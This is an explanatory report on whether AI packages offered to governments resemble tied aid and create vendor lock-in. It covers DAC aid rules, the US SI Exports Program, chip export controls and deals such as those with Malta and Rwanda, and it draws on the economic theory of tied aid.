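# Tied technology assistance and vendor lock-in in national AI programs

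## What tied assistance and vendor lock-in are

Tied aid is foreign aid that the recipient may spend only on goods and services from the donor country or a small group of countries. Donor governments have debated the practice since the 1960s. Vendor lock-in is a term from the technology business for a customer staying with a supplier only because leaving costs too much. Both ideas apply to the AI packages that companies and governments now offer to other governments. These packages combine computing power, access to AI models, training and money for startups, all from one company or one country's companies.

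Suppose a provider offers a ministry in a lower-middle-income country free staff access to its AI model, half-price compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), and money for a local startup fund. This example is a composite, but companies have offered something close to each part. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, from September 2026, American public bodies pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with governments, it proposed national startup funds that would combine local money with its own. The ministry has to work out whether an offer like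 this has the drawbacks that critics attribute to tied aid, and whether the help is worth having anyway.

### What counts as aid

Donors report their aid to the Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a body of donor governments within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The committee's current definitions are in the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026), which the DAC approved in May 2026. To count as official development assistance (ODA), money must come from a government body and go to a country or territory on the DAC's list of recipients, or to an eligible international organisation. Its main objective must be the economic development and welfare of developing countries. It must also be concessional, which means its terms are more generous to the recipient than market terms.

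A grant passes that last test automatically. For a loan, the donor calculates the grant element, the share that is in effect a gift:

grant element = (face value − present value of all repayments) ÷ face value

Present value is what future payments are worth today at a chosen discount rate. The DAC sets both the discount rate and the minimum grant element according to the borrower's income. For the poorest countries, the rate is 9% and the minimum is 45%. For lower-middle-income countries they are 7% and 15%, and for upper-middle-income countries 6% and 10%.

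Suppose a country borrows $100 million at 2% interest, paid yearly, with the whole principal due after ten years. If the borrower is a lower-middle-income country, the repayments are worth about $65 million today, so the grant element is about 35% and the loan easily qualifies as aid. If the borrower is one of the poorest countries, the same loan has a grant element of 44.9%, which is just below the higher minimum for that group, so it does not count as aid.

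This arithmetic does not account for who gets the contracts. Even a very soft loan can require that every dollar go to the lender's own companies, so the DAC has donors report tying status separately. Aid is untied if the recipient can use it freely to buy from substantially all aid-receiving countries and from all the donors that adhere to the DAC's 2001 recommendation on untying. It is partially untied if the recipient must buy from a shorter list of countries, which still has to include substantially all aid recipients and may include the donor. All other aid is tied.

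Aid counts as tied unless the donor clearly specifies the eligible countries when it makes the offer. An informal understanding between the two governments can tie aid as firmly as a written clause. OECD's *Untied aid in Development Co-operation* describes budget support as inherently untied because the recipient decides how to spend it.

### Why and how donors tie

Donors and their critics explain tying differently. In July 2002, Japan's aid agency, JICA, introduced loans called Special Terms for Economic Partnership (STEP). Their stated aim was to make Japanese aid more visible to citizens of Japan and the recipient countries by using the technology and know-how of Japanese firms. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups on debt and development, argues in *Unravelling Tied Aid* that tying puts donors' commercial priorities ahead of the needs of people living in poverty. The two accounts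 are compatible, since a bridge with a Japanese contractor's name on it advertises both the aid and the contractor. DAC members acknowledge a less commercial reason in the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001), where they accept that a donor may want to keep a sense of national involvement when it sends experts and advice.

The most direct way to tie assistance is to restrict bidders by nationality. For STEP loans, which can cover the full cost of a project, JICA permits two kinds of prime contractor. One is a Japanese company that is incorporated in Japan and has suitable facilities of its own.

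Under a minimum national content rule, a donor instead lets foreign firms compete for the contract but requires a set share of its value, say a third, to come from the donor country. Single sourcing goes further, because the buyer negotiates with one named supplier and invites no other bids.

The recipient may also never receive the money itself. *Aiding Transparency* (Hubbard, 2007) described concessional loans from China Exim Bank, a state bank, to Chinese exporting firms that build infrastructure and facilities abroad. The average loan was $20–30 million, though Hubbard warned that the available sources supported only tentative conclusions. DAC rules allow grants in cash or in kind. Free software licences for a ministry's staff are a grant in kind, as donated tractors are, and the donor has already chosen the product.

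Some methods of tying aid do not appear in the loan agreement. *Unravelling Tied Aid* gives the example of a donor that advertises a tender only in its own language. Such aid is legally untied but may still be tied in practice. The OECD therefore tracks both the tying status that donors report and the home countries of the suppliers that win the untied contracts. If the donor's own firms win most of these contracts, the donor may be favouring them, or they may have made the best bids.

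### What a government buys for a national AI program

A national AI program is a government's plan for getting AI systems built, bought and used in its country. Chile's has 177 actions across 14 ministries, according to Constantin. These plans can be long, but most of the purchases in them fall into a few kinds.

Compute is usually the most expensive part of a national AI program, whether the government builds a data centre or rents capacity from a cloud company. The government also needs AI models. It can pay a company for access to a model that runs on the company's servers, or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on hardware of its choosing. Data systems connect compute and models to the work of government by holding a ministry's records, keeping them secure and feeding them to the model. The other parts are skills, mostly training for civil servants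 and programmers, and support for startups. A full-stack package is a single offer that covers everything from chips and cloud to finished applications.

Governments can also fund startups themselves. In November 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa announced plans for a South African venture capital fund, starting at 100 million rand, and a credit guarantee fund for AI and technology startups. According to SAnews' *SA eyes R100m venture capital fund to support AI start-ups* (2026), the government would seek to match commitments from entrepreneurs. Press releases may describe both cash and cloud credits as startup support. Founders can spend cash from a fund like this on any supplier's tools, unless the fund's rules forbid it, but cloud credits only give them free or discounted use of one company's cloud.

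### One country or one company

The ministry in the opening example would depend on a single firm, which is a tighter limit than most tied aid imposes. Under country tying, the recipient must buy from one country's suppliers, but those suppliers can still compete. For example, several Japanese builders may bid for a STEP contract. If an AI package required American models without naming a company, OpenAI and Anthropic could undercut each other.

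Vendor tying limits the recipient to one firm, which faces no competition. Without a second quote, the ministry's only bargaining power is its freedom to walk away. The distinction between tying aid to a vendor and tying it to a country blurs when the donor country has only one company able to do the job, since a nationality rule then determines the vendor. The DAC's categories do not help here because they classify aid by the countries that may supply it, not by the number of firms.

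### Switching costs and lock-in

Switching costs are the money, time and risk of moving from one supplier to another. For a ministry that uses AI, they include rewriting the software that calls the old model, testing the new model on the ministry's own tasks, moving records, and retraining staff. Lock-in exists when these costs exceed what the customer would gain by moving.

Suppose the ministry pays its provider $1 million a year, and a rival offers an equally good service for $800,000. Switching would save the ministry $600,000 in fees over the next three years. If the switch costs $400,000, the ministry should make it. If it costs $900,000, the ministry will stay and keep paying the higher price, so it is locked in. A ministry that stays because its provider is the best is not locked in, however long it stays.

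Tying restricts a recipient's choice when aid is offered, while lock-in builds up with use, so either can occur without the other. A donor that ships one load of tied fertiliser restricts the recipient's choice, but the recipient can buy elsewhere the next year at little cost. A ministry that chose its software by open tender may find five years later that it cannot afford to switch.

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic shows how vendor lock-in could grow without much tied assistance. Under a three-year memorandum of understanding, Anthropic gives government developers its Claude models and the coding tool Claude Code, along with training and API credits, which pay for other software to use a model. The memorandum also formalises an earlier education deal that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, notes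 that the memorandum is non-binding but argues that the dependence it creates is harder to undo, because programmers learn one company's tools and officials design health ministry workflows around one company's model. This is a prediction in an opinion piece and is not based on measured switching costs. Sofi also accepts that Rwanda is making a calculated bet that attracting large technology partners early will draw in more investment.

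### Whose money it is

Much of what is called AI assistance is not aid as the DAC defines it. The OECD directives separate official transactions, which government bodies undertake at their own risk, from private ones, which firms and individuals make with their own funds. In Rwanda's education project, Anthropic pays the model and API costs and the training company ALX supplies the teaching and delivery, according to *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education. Anthropic's contribution is company money, so it is private. DAC statistics can include a firm's gifts among private charitable flows, but only if the motive is not primarily commercial, which is hard for an outsider to establish when a company gives away its own product.

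Other cases are closer to ordinary selling. The American discount is a vendor's offer to governments in a rich country. In November 2026, Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI on civil service training and help for startups. The memorandum commits neither side to invest or buy anything. The deal has a form of government backing, since OpenAI is an anchor partner in the American SI Exports Program, through which the US Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad. But export promotion is not aid either. Even when a government puts up money, it may do so through an officially supported export credit, which is a loan, guarantee or insurance that helps a foreign customer buy from exporters in that government's country. Such a credit is tied by its purpose, and because that purpose is commercial, it does not count as ODA.

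Calling an AI package tied aid is an analogy, and it is strongest on the restriction itself, because a recipient that can use the help only with one supplier has lost its choice of supplier, whoever pays. The analogy is weakest when the package is compared with untied aid. A donor that ties a $10 million grant could have given the same $10 million untied, so economists can ask how much the recipient lost because of the tie. A company that gives away access to its own model may have no untied version to offer, and a ministry that refuses may get nothing.

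### Three charges to test

Critics accuse tied aid of raising prices, of enriching elites and of leaving countries dependent.

Critics say tied assistance inflates prices because it removes competition. The usual measure is the tying cost, which is the extra price of the tied goods as a percentage of the best available price for comparable ones. If a ministry pays $12 million for servers it could have bought for $10 million, the tying cost is 20%. In an AI program, the evidence of inflated prices would be a government paying more over the whole deal, including the years after the free period, than the best rival price for a comparable service.

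Elite capture means that officials or well-connected firms take benefits meant for the wider population. A startup fund is an obvious place to look for it because somebody has to choose the recipients. The evidence would be grants, credits or contracts going to politically connected firms more often than to equally qualified unconnected ones.

Dependence is the hardest of these to identify. A country may rely on a foreign supplier for years and be content, so heavy use alone is weak evidence of it. Stronger evidence would be a government that renews on worse terms because it cannot afford to switch to a better offer, or a public service that stops when the credits run out.

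## What current AI partnerships require of governments

The terms of an AI package largely determine whether it raises prices, enriches insiders or leaves a country dependent. A government needs to know who pays, which companies may supply the parts, which parts it must accept together, who will own and run the equipment, how long the deal lasts and how it can leave. The United States has published detailed rules for its AI export program. The public knows much less about the deals that companies sign directly with governments, and Malta's government has refused to release its agreement with OpenAI.

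### The American export program

The program dates from the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025. The order aims to spread American AI technologies, standards and governance models around the world, strengthen ties with allies, keep the United States technologically dominant, and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. It does not aim to promote economic development in the buying country, so the program is export promotion with a security purpose, even when the buyer is poor. The program began as the American AI Exports Program, but the Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program because a later executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

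In April 2026, the US Commerce Department invited consortia of companies to assemble standing packages that American officials would offer to foreign governments and businesses (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). Each package must cover five layers: hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services; data pipelines and labelling systems; AI models; security measures; and applications for a particular use, such as health care or government administration.

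The rules on who may supply differ by layer. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. An American brand on a server is not enough. If a consortium falls short, Commerce can ask it to adjust its proposal or approve the package anyway. A consortium must also disclose any hardware from a company in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

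The ownership test for AI models is stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the entity that holds the model's intellectual property, and no country of concern may own or control any such entity. The test is looser for open-weight models, which a qualifying American company can include in a package by handling their deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A French open-weight model could therefore qualify, but a Chinese one could not, even if an American company ran it on American servers.

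Data, security and application companies may come from anywhere outside the countries of concern, so a Kenyan firm could supply the health application in a package for Kenya. But every consortium needs a lead company, called the anchor member, which must be incorporated and based in the United States and have no foreign parent. JICA's STEP loans similarly restrict who can be the prime contractor.

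The Commerce Department can waive the hardware and model rules for a partner country's own companies. Under this National Champion exception, a foreign company can be the largest hardware supplier, provide the models, or do both, but only in a package for its home country and only if the Commerce Secretary finds that its participation advances the American national interest. A government with a capable data centre company or model developer could press an American consortium to include it. A country without such a company gets nothing from the exception.

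### What the buyer has to take, and who pays

A consortium must be able to provide all five layers, but a buyer may take only some of them, such as the security tools and one application. In November 2026 Commerce also announced a route for consortia that form around a particular overseas deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Applications opened on November 30.

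The program therefore does not require a ministry that wants one layer to buy all five, although a seller still might. A seller could discount an application only for customers that also use its cloud, or build the application to run only there. The call for proposals does not forbid this or request separate prices for each layer. It also does not limit prices or contract lengths, or require that buyers be able to move their data out and leave. The buyer and seller have to settle these matters in the contract.

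The buyer pays for the package, while the US government helps sell it and may help with borrowing. The executive order lists the tools that federal agencies should use: direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance, credit guarantees, technical assistance and feasibility studies. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names the Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation and the US Trade and Development Agency among the agencies meant to help. The Commerce Department gives the packages it selects, called designated packages, priority in referrals for this financing.

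A referral does not guarantee a loan, because each agency still applies its own lending standards. The International Trade Administration states that designation does not guarantee financing, an export licence or a contract. If a ministry signs up for a $50 million package expecting an American loan and the lender turns it down, the ministry has to find the $50 million elsewhere, unless the contract is conditional on the loan. If the lender approves the loan, the ministry has to repay it, unlike the free licences and credits that AI companies hand out.

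The rules also leave open who will own the equipment. Each proposal must explain in general terms which companies will build, own, operate and support the package. A ministry could own the servers in its own building or rent capacity in a data centre that belongs to an American cloud company. This choice strongly affects lock-in, because a ministry that owns its machines can load a different model onto them, while one that rents may have to move its records and software to another company's cloud before it can change anything. Commerce intends to protect confidential commercial information in the proposals, so a prospective buyer may learn the details only in negotiations.

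### Thirty-three packages on the menu

Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department designated 33 packages, which American commercial diplomats now offer abroad as a "menu". A ministry can use one package to bargain over another, so it is in a better position than a recipient with a single offer.

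The 33 consortia offer less competition than their number suggests, however. Only 19 companies lead them, because several, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead more than one. A company can also join any number of consortia, so rival packages may contain the same chips or the same model. A ministry comparing two such packages could bargain over the price of installation and support, but it would have no second quote for the shared component.

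One company can also supply several layers of a package. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, describes a package led by the business software company Salesforce. It runs on Salesforce's cloud architecture, and Informatica, a Salesforce-owned data company, handles data governance. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, run through Salesforce's Agentforce platform on models from Salesforce or other companies. A customer could probably change the model fairly easily, but replacing Agentforce would be harder because the customer's agents and working procedures would depend on it. The program's nationality rules don't address this kind of dependence.

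A consortium can use local partners in the buyer's country to install and maintain systems and train staff. These contracts are an obvious opportunity for elite capture, because an official's relatives or allies may own the partner companies. The call excludes local partners from countries of concern, but it doesn't require a consortium to name a local partner outside its own membership unless the name is needed to calculate American hardware content. Commerce can therefore designate a package without knowing who will get the local work.

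The U.S. Department of Commerce does look into some people's records, and its *FAQs* give a criminal investigation or indictment over export controls as an example of a disqualifying security concern. American law against bribing foreign officials also still applies to the companies. But a buyer that wants to know who owns the local subcontractors would do well to require that information in its own tender and publish it.

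### Washington's case

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued for the program at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him defining real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He advised governments to seek strategic autonomy and fast adoption instead of full self-sufficiency. He argued that countries that build with American components get the best technology and can keep sensitive data within their borders. He also warned that developing countries were falling behind, and urged them to use AI in health care, education, energy, agriculture and public services.

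The administration announced practical help at the same summit. The National Champion exception is meant to bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the packages. The US Tech Prosperity Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps, is to send volunteers with technical skills to help public services use applications. New financing includes a Treasury fund at the World Bank.

Much of this case is persuasive. Very few countries could make their own advanced chips at a reasonable cost, so most governments are choosing among foreign suppliers, and a ministry that waits for a domestic system may have none for years. The argument about data is weaker. Keeping health records in a local data centre protects them from some risks, but the ministry may still rely on a foreign company for the model, its updates and repairs.

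Washington also wants to keep governments from choosing Chinese systems. Commerce generally considers a proposal stronger when American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A credible Chinese offer can therefore give the buyer bargaining power, but the buyer cannot get both American and Chinese technology from one consortium. A ministry that wanted American servers and a Chinese open-weight model would have to buy the servers and install the model itself, if the terms of the sale allowed it.

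The program is meant to do more than sell equipment. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of international trade, said in an International Trade Administration statement that it would help ensure the next generation of AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values." The executive order directs the State Department to help partner countries create regulatory and data environments that suit American AI systems. It also calls for analysis of foreign regulations that make American products less competitive. None of this is a condition of purchase, but American diplomats may take an interest in the AI laws of governments that buy a package.

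Common standards could help buyers as well as sellers. At the summit the administration announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on standards to let AI agents from different makers operate together. If vendors follow them, a ministry could replace one company's agent without rebuilding everything connected to it. If the standards suit only American products, they would make it easier to switch between American vendors but might make it harder to switch to any other.

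Some American critics doubt that the program adds enough to what companies would do on their own. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to treat it as economic statecraft and not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They are concerned with American strategy, but the same question matters to buyers. If Microsoft would have sold a ministry the same service at the same price without the program, the ministry gains much less from the American government's endorsement than it would from a loan guarantee that makes an otherwise unaffordable project possible.

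### The November 2026 chip rule

An export control can favour one country's companies without any aid or loan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The bureau, which controls sensitive exports for the Commerce Department, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced American chips they cannot buy directly. The rule also requires a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to forbidden users.

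The licence requirement for the five countries does not cover chips for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exporter must meet certain reporting requirements for the sale, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

Suppose Thailand's government invites bids to run a national AI data centre. A Thai company and the Thai subsidiary of an American cloud company both bid, planning to buy the same chips at the same price. The American subsidiary can order its chips without a licence. The Thai company must apply for one, wait, and risk refusal. If the wait lasts six months and the company's empty building and idle staff cost $1 million a month, it has to bid $6 million more or take the loss. Officials who need the data centre by a fixed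 date may also mark the Thai bid down for the licensing risk alone.

These figures are invented, but the disadvantage follows directly from the rule. Nobody has given Thailand anything, and no contract requires it to hire an American operator. It can still choose the Thai company and support its licence application. But the ministry has less real competition than its tender appears to offer, which is the harm critics attribute to tied aid.

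The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a security measure to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. The exemption also makes sense for security, since Washington can more easily investigate and punish a company headquartered in the United States. Security may well be the whole motive, but the Thai bidder's costs would be the same.

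The rule also makes the export program more valuable to the companies in it, because designated packages can get priority handling of their export licence applications and sales to five more countries now need a licence. A Thai operator that buys through a designated consortium may get its chips sooner than one that buys on its own. The bureau does not describe the two policies as designed together, but their combined effect is to give local operators a reason to work with an American consortium.

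Some restrictions still apply after the chips are sold. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure in the export rules that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 AI chip has a rating of about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. The limit also applies across linked data centres and to owners who had no part in the original export.

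A government could therefore pay the full price for a national data centre and still need American permission to rent much of it to a Chinese customer. The ministry in charge would have to plan its income accordingly. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Some of this may change, since the bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

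A government can also negotiate its access to chips directly. In November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal also requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities.

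Qatar is a rich buyer, and the US Commerce Department values the exports at tens of billions of dollars, so the deal does not resemble aid. Yet two thirds of the permitted chips are reserved for American operators. That may partly reflect what American companies had already planned to build in Qatar, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Qatar wanted a larger share for QAI. Under the deal, QAI can have no more than 100,000 chips, whatever it is willing to pay.

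### OpenAI's offer and the Malta deal

When OpenAI first described OpenAI for Countries in 2025, it proposed to help partner countries build data centres on their own soil and to provide a version of ChatGPT suited to their languages and cultures, in addition to the joint startup funds. It planned to coordinate with the American government and set a first goal of ten projects. Partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate, the data centre project that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank.

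The investment in Stargate has no close parallel in ordinary tied aid, because the partner country would put its own capital into the provider's business. A share of Stargate's profits could make this a good investment, but a finance ministry should compare it with other uses of the money and not count it as part of the help the country receives.

OpenAI has since presented the program as more flexible. In its announcement of the Malta deal, it says that each partnership follows local priorities, which may be education, public services, workforce training or startup support (OpenAI, 2026). It says it already supports national education systems in Estonia and Greece. The Malta deal itself involves a course and subscriptions, with no data centre or startup fund.

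In Malta, anyone who completes a course of about two hours, developed by the University of Malta, gets a free one-year subscription. Residents sign up through the national electronic identity system, and Maltese citizens abroad can also take part. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state body, manages distribution. OpenAI's announcement mentions only ChatGPT Plus, but the Government of Malta (2026) describes a partnership with two companies that lets each participant choose either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot.

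This choice makes the arrangement less restrictive than OpenAI's announcement suggests, because students can use Microsoft's Copilot instead and the government can compare how the two perform. However, the two options are not entirely independent, since Microsoft launched Copilot on OpenAI's models. Both companies are American, and the scheme offers no free subscription to a European provider's assistant.

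Malta's government announced the initiative in October 2025 as part of its 2026 budget. The deal grew out of diplomatic contacts soon afterwards, when Ian Borg, the deputy prime minister, held meetings in Silicon Valley and Maltese diplomats put OpenAI in touch with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Malta launches AI for everyone course partners with OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026).

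The financial terms were not public when the deal began, and how much Malta pays is still unknown. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) reports that part of a €100 million budget fund for digital and AI adoption has gone into the partnership. The Next Web (2026) calculated that a year of ChatGPT Plus for all of Malta's roughly 540,000 people would cost about $130 million at the retail price of $20 a month each. It added that OpenAI's real cost would be far lower and that the price was presumably discounted.

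The possible value is much lower when based on actual use. In November 2026, economy minister Silvio Schembri told parliament that about 50,000 people had applied for the course and about 32,000 had finished it. If all 32,000 chose ChatGPT Plus, the subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million at retail prices, or 6% of the widely quoted figure. Malta may have paid much less, or a fixed sum that looks expensive for 32,000 people, but it is impossible to tell which without the contract.

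Schembri declined to publish the contract when Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked him to put a copy before the house. The minister said it contained confidential and commercially sensitive information and offered to let Carabott see it in private, according to the Maltese newspaper Illum's report *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. His answer did not include the deal's value or the parties' obligations.

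Companies have an interest in keeping discounts private, because other customers would ask for the same price. But when the price is secret, a ministry in another country considering a similar scheme cannot tell whether its quote is higher than Malta's, and Maltese voters cannot tell whether their government got a good price.

The risk of lock-in from the Malta deal looks modest. When the free year ends, users can stop using ChatGPT, pay for it, or move to another assistant. They may lose some saved conversations and familiar habits, but no public service has to be rebuilt. The risk would be greater if Maltese ministries began to run their own work on the same provider's system, because the state would then bear the switching costs.

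### Poorer countries and the open-weight alternative

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic reaches further into government than Malta's scheme because it supplies tools to the developers who build public systems. The memorandum is non-binding, so Rwanda can leave without breaking a contract, but Anthropic can also stop supplying the credits. A ministry that builds a clinic booking system on free access therefore needs a budget for when that access ends, even if it never wants to switch suppliers.

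A government that wants fewer conditions can download an open-weight model. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish some of the leading ones. The government can keep running the model after a dispute with the developer or the developer's government, and can move it to another data centre. If it runs the model on its own servers, the records the model processes need not leave the country. The program that the United States promotes abroad excludes these models from its packages, so a government usually has to arrange this option itself.

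A ministry that runs a published model needs servers, engineers and a security team, or must hire a company that has them. It must check the licence for limits on use, and test the model for political bias and hidden flaws. It will get new versions only if the developer keeps publishing them. The servers will often contain American chips, and the November rule may delay their delivery to Thailand or Brazil.

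Adopting a Chinese open-weight model is also very different from buying a full Chinese package. If a Chinese company supplied the chips, cloud, model and financing together, the recipient would face the same questions about price and exit as with an American package. Some governments have already faced them with earlier Chinese-financed networks and data centres.

The table compares the main arrangements. "Not stated" means that the official rules or announcement contain no such term, and "unpublished" means that the government has withheld it.

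| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may supply | What comes together | Who owns or runs the equipment | Length | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American SI Exports package | Buyer, perhaps with an American loan or guarantee | American-led consortium, with no members from countries of concern | Seller must offer five layers; buyer may take fewer | Depends on the package | Left to the contract | Left to the contract |
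| Qatar chip deal | Buyers; no subsidy stated | American chip exporters | Chips and security conditions | QAI (up to 100,000 chips); American companies (up to 200,000) | Through 2028 | Not stated |
| OpenAI for Countries, 2025 offer | OpenAI and the partner country | OpenAI with its partners | Data centre, ChatGPT, startup fund and investment in Stargate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Malta's AI course and subscriptions | Malta, reportedly; amount unpublished | OpenAI or Microsoft, as each participant chooses | A course, then one subscription | The providers | One year per person | Unpublished |
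| Rwanda and Anthropic | Anthropic, for models and credits | Anthropic | Models, coding tool, training and credits | The provider | Three years | Non-binding |
| Open-weight model on a government's own servers | Government | Any hardware or support company | Nothing | Government | As long as the licence allows | Government can install another model |

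## Why tying can cost or help a recipient: the economic theory

A government can accept a tied offer without losing anything. Whether it loses depends on what it would have bought without the restriction and on how much power the seller has over it, both at the start and when the contract comes up for renewal. Economists worked out the first point in the 1960s for foreign aid and the second later, largely with computers and software in mind.

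### When a tie binds

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati set out the basic test in a 1967 study in the United Nations' *Problems and policies of financing*. Suppose the United States gives India $300 million that India must spend on American goods. If India would have bought $350 million of American goods anyway after comparing suppliers around the world, the condition has no effect on its purchases.

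India can get around the condition even if it would rather spend much of the grant elsewhere. For example, India might want to spend only $140 million of the grant on American goods, while the tie forces it to spend the other $160 million on them too. If it is also spending $210 million of its own foreign exchange on American goods, it can use the grant to pay for $160 million of those purchases and spend the same amount of its own money in any country. Economists call money fungible when a recipient can substitute one source of funds for another in this way.

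Fungibility cannot fully offset tying when the grant exceeds the amount the recipient wants to spend on the donor's goods. If India received a $300 million tied grant but wanted only $220 million of American goods in total, it would have to spend the other $80 million in the United States against its wishes. Only this remainder, which Bhagwati called the hard core of tied aid, constrains the recipient.

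Cloud credits can be as good as cash when they replace spending the recipient had already planned. A ministry that already pays a provider $5 million a year and then receives $3 million in credits for the same services can cut its bill by $3 million and spend the savings on teachers. A ministry that pays the provider only $1 million a year can save only $1 million. It has to use the other $2 million in credits on cloud services it had not planned to buy, which may be useful but are worth less to it than $2 million in cash.

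A recipient could also escape a tie by reselling the tied goods. Kemp (2005), in *Aid Tied to the Donor's Exports*, points out that a tie on ordinary consumer goods works only if the recipient government somehow stops households from reselling them on world markets. A ministry can rarely resell its cloud credits or staff licences, so it has to shift its own budget to get around the tie.

Donors can also make it harder for a recipient to offset tying by swapping the aid for its own spending. The United Nations study describes growing interest in tying aid to the goods in which the donor's industries were least competitive. A recipient buys few such goods with its own money, so it has little spending to swap. An AI company has the same effect, intentionally or not, when it gives away a new product that no ministry has budgeted for.

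### How a binding tie raises the price

A binding tie costs the recipient money because the best supplier may be in another country, and because the supplier inside the tie may charge more, knowing the buyer cannot go elsewhere. Overcharging is likely to be worst under vendor tying, where no other firm can bid.

Holding an international tender doesn't necessarily solve this. Once foreign firms know that a project depends on one country's money, they have little reason to prepare a bid, and the remaining firms can guess that they face little competition. In the 1960s, American manufacturers often charged less abroad than at home because they faced foreign rivals there, but they generally charged aid-financed buyers the higher home price. When Bhagwati raised this with procurement officers at one aid mission, they thought it perfectly legitimate. In Pakistan, suppliers lowered their quotes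 once they learned that the buyer would pay in cash or with untied credit, according to evidence quoted in the United Nations study.

Export credits can cost a recipient money because the prospect of a loan affects its choice of supplier. Defenders of these credits argue that they cost the recipient nothing, since it picks its supplier before applying for the loan. But a recipient may pick an Italian firm with access to cheap Italian credit over a German firm that has none, even if the German firm would have made the best offer with credit on the same terms. The American program for exporting AI packages raises the same issue. A consortium that wins an open tender with the help of an American loan guarantee has won fairly under the rules, but the result doesn't show that its equipment was the best value.

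Tying aid can also cost the recipient money long after delivery. Imported machines may need more expensive spare parts, repairs and fuel than the alternatives, which a buyer who compares only purchase prices will miss. A donor may also steer the recipient towards projects that suit the donor's firms, or increase the imported share of a project that local firms could have built.

In models of whole economies, a large transfer can change world prices and leave the donor better off and the recipient worse off. In Kemp's model this can happen even with only two countries trading. Michael and Marrewijk (1998), in *Tied to Capital or Untied Foreign Aid?*, also found that this outcome is possible, though untied aid was better for the recipient under plausible conditions. These effects should be small for a single ministry's AI contract.

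### The case for tying

Tying may keep aid budgets larger than they would otherwise be, because exporters who expect contracts have a reason to lobby for aid and voters may prefer spending that employs people at home. The United Nations study accepts that some assistance, including part of Japan's lending at the time, exists for this reason, and that it would make no sense to expect the same amount if that aid were untied.

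Whether untying aid helps the recipient depends on how much the donor would cut its budget in response. If tied goods cost 20% more than the same goods on the open market, $120 million of tied aid buys what $100 million of untied aid would. In that case, untying helps the recipient only if the donor cuts the budget by less than a sixth.

The evidence that donors would make such cuts is weak. By 2006, DAC donors had formally untied 82% of their aid to the least developed countries. *The Developmental Effectiveness of Untied Aid* (Clay, Geddes and colleagues, 2008) found that untying had done no apparent damage to support for aid, though the donors that untied most readily may have been those whose voters already supported aid. *Tied Aid and Donor Generosity* (Mashman, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, tested whether donors commit more aid when they tie more of it. The first results suggested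 that they commit less, later ones suggested a relationship that changes direction, and Mashman called the findings inconclusive.

Tied aid can also cost donors less than their budgets show. In the model in *Transfers, returns to scale, tied aid and monopolistic competition* (1996), aid tied to particular manufactured goods creates profits for firms in the donor country, and those profits return most of the transfer to that country.

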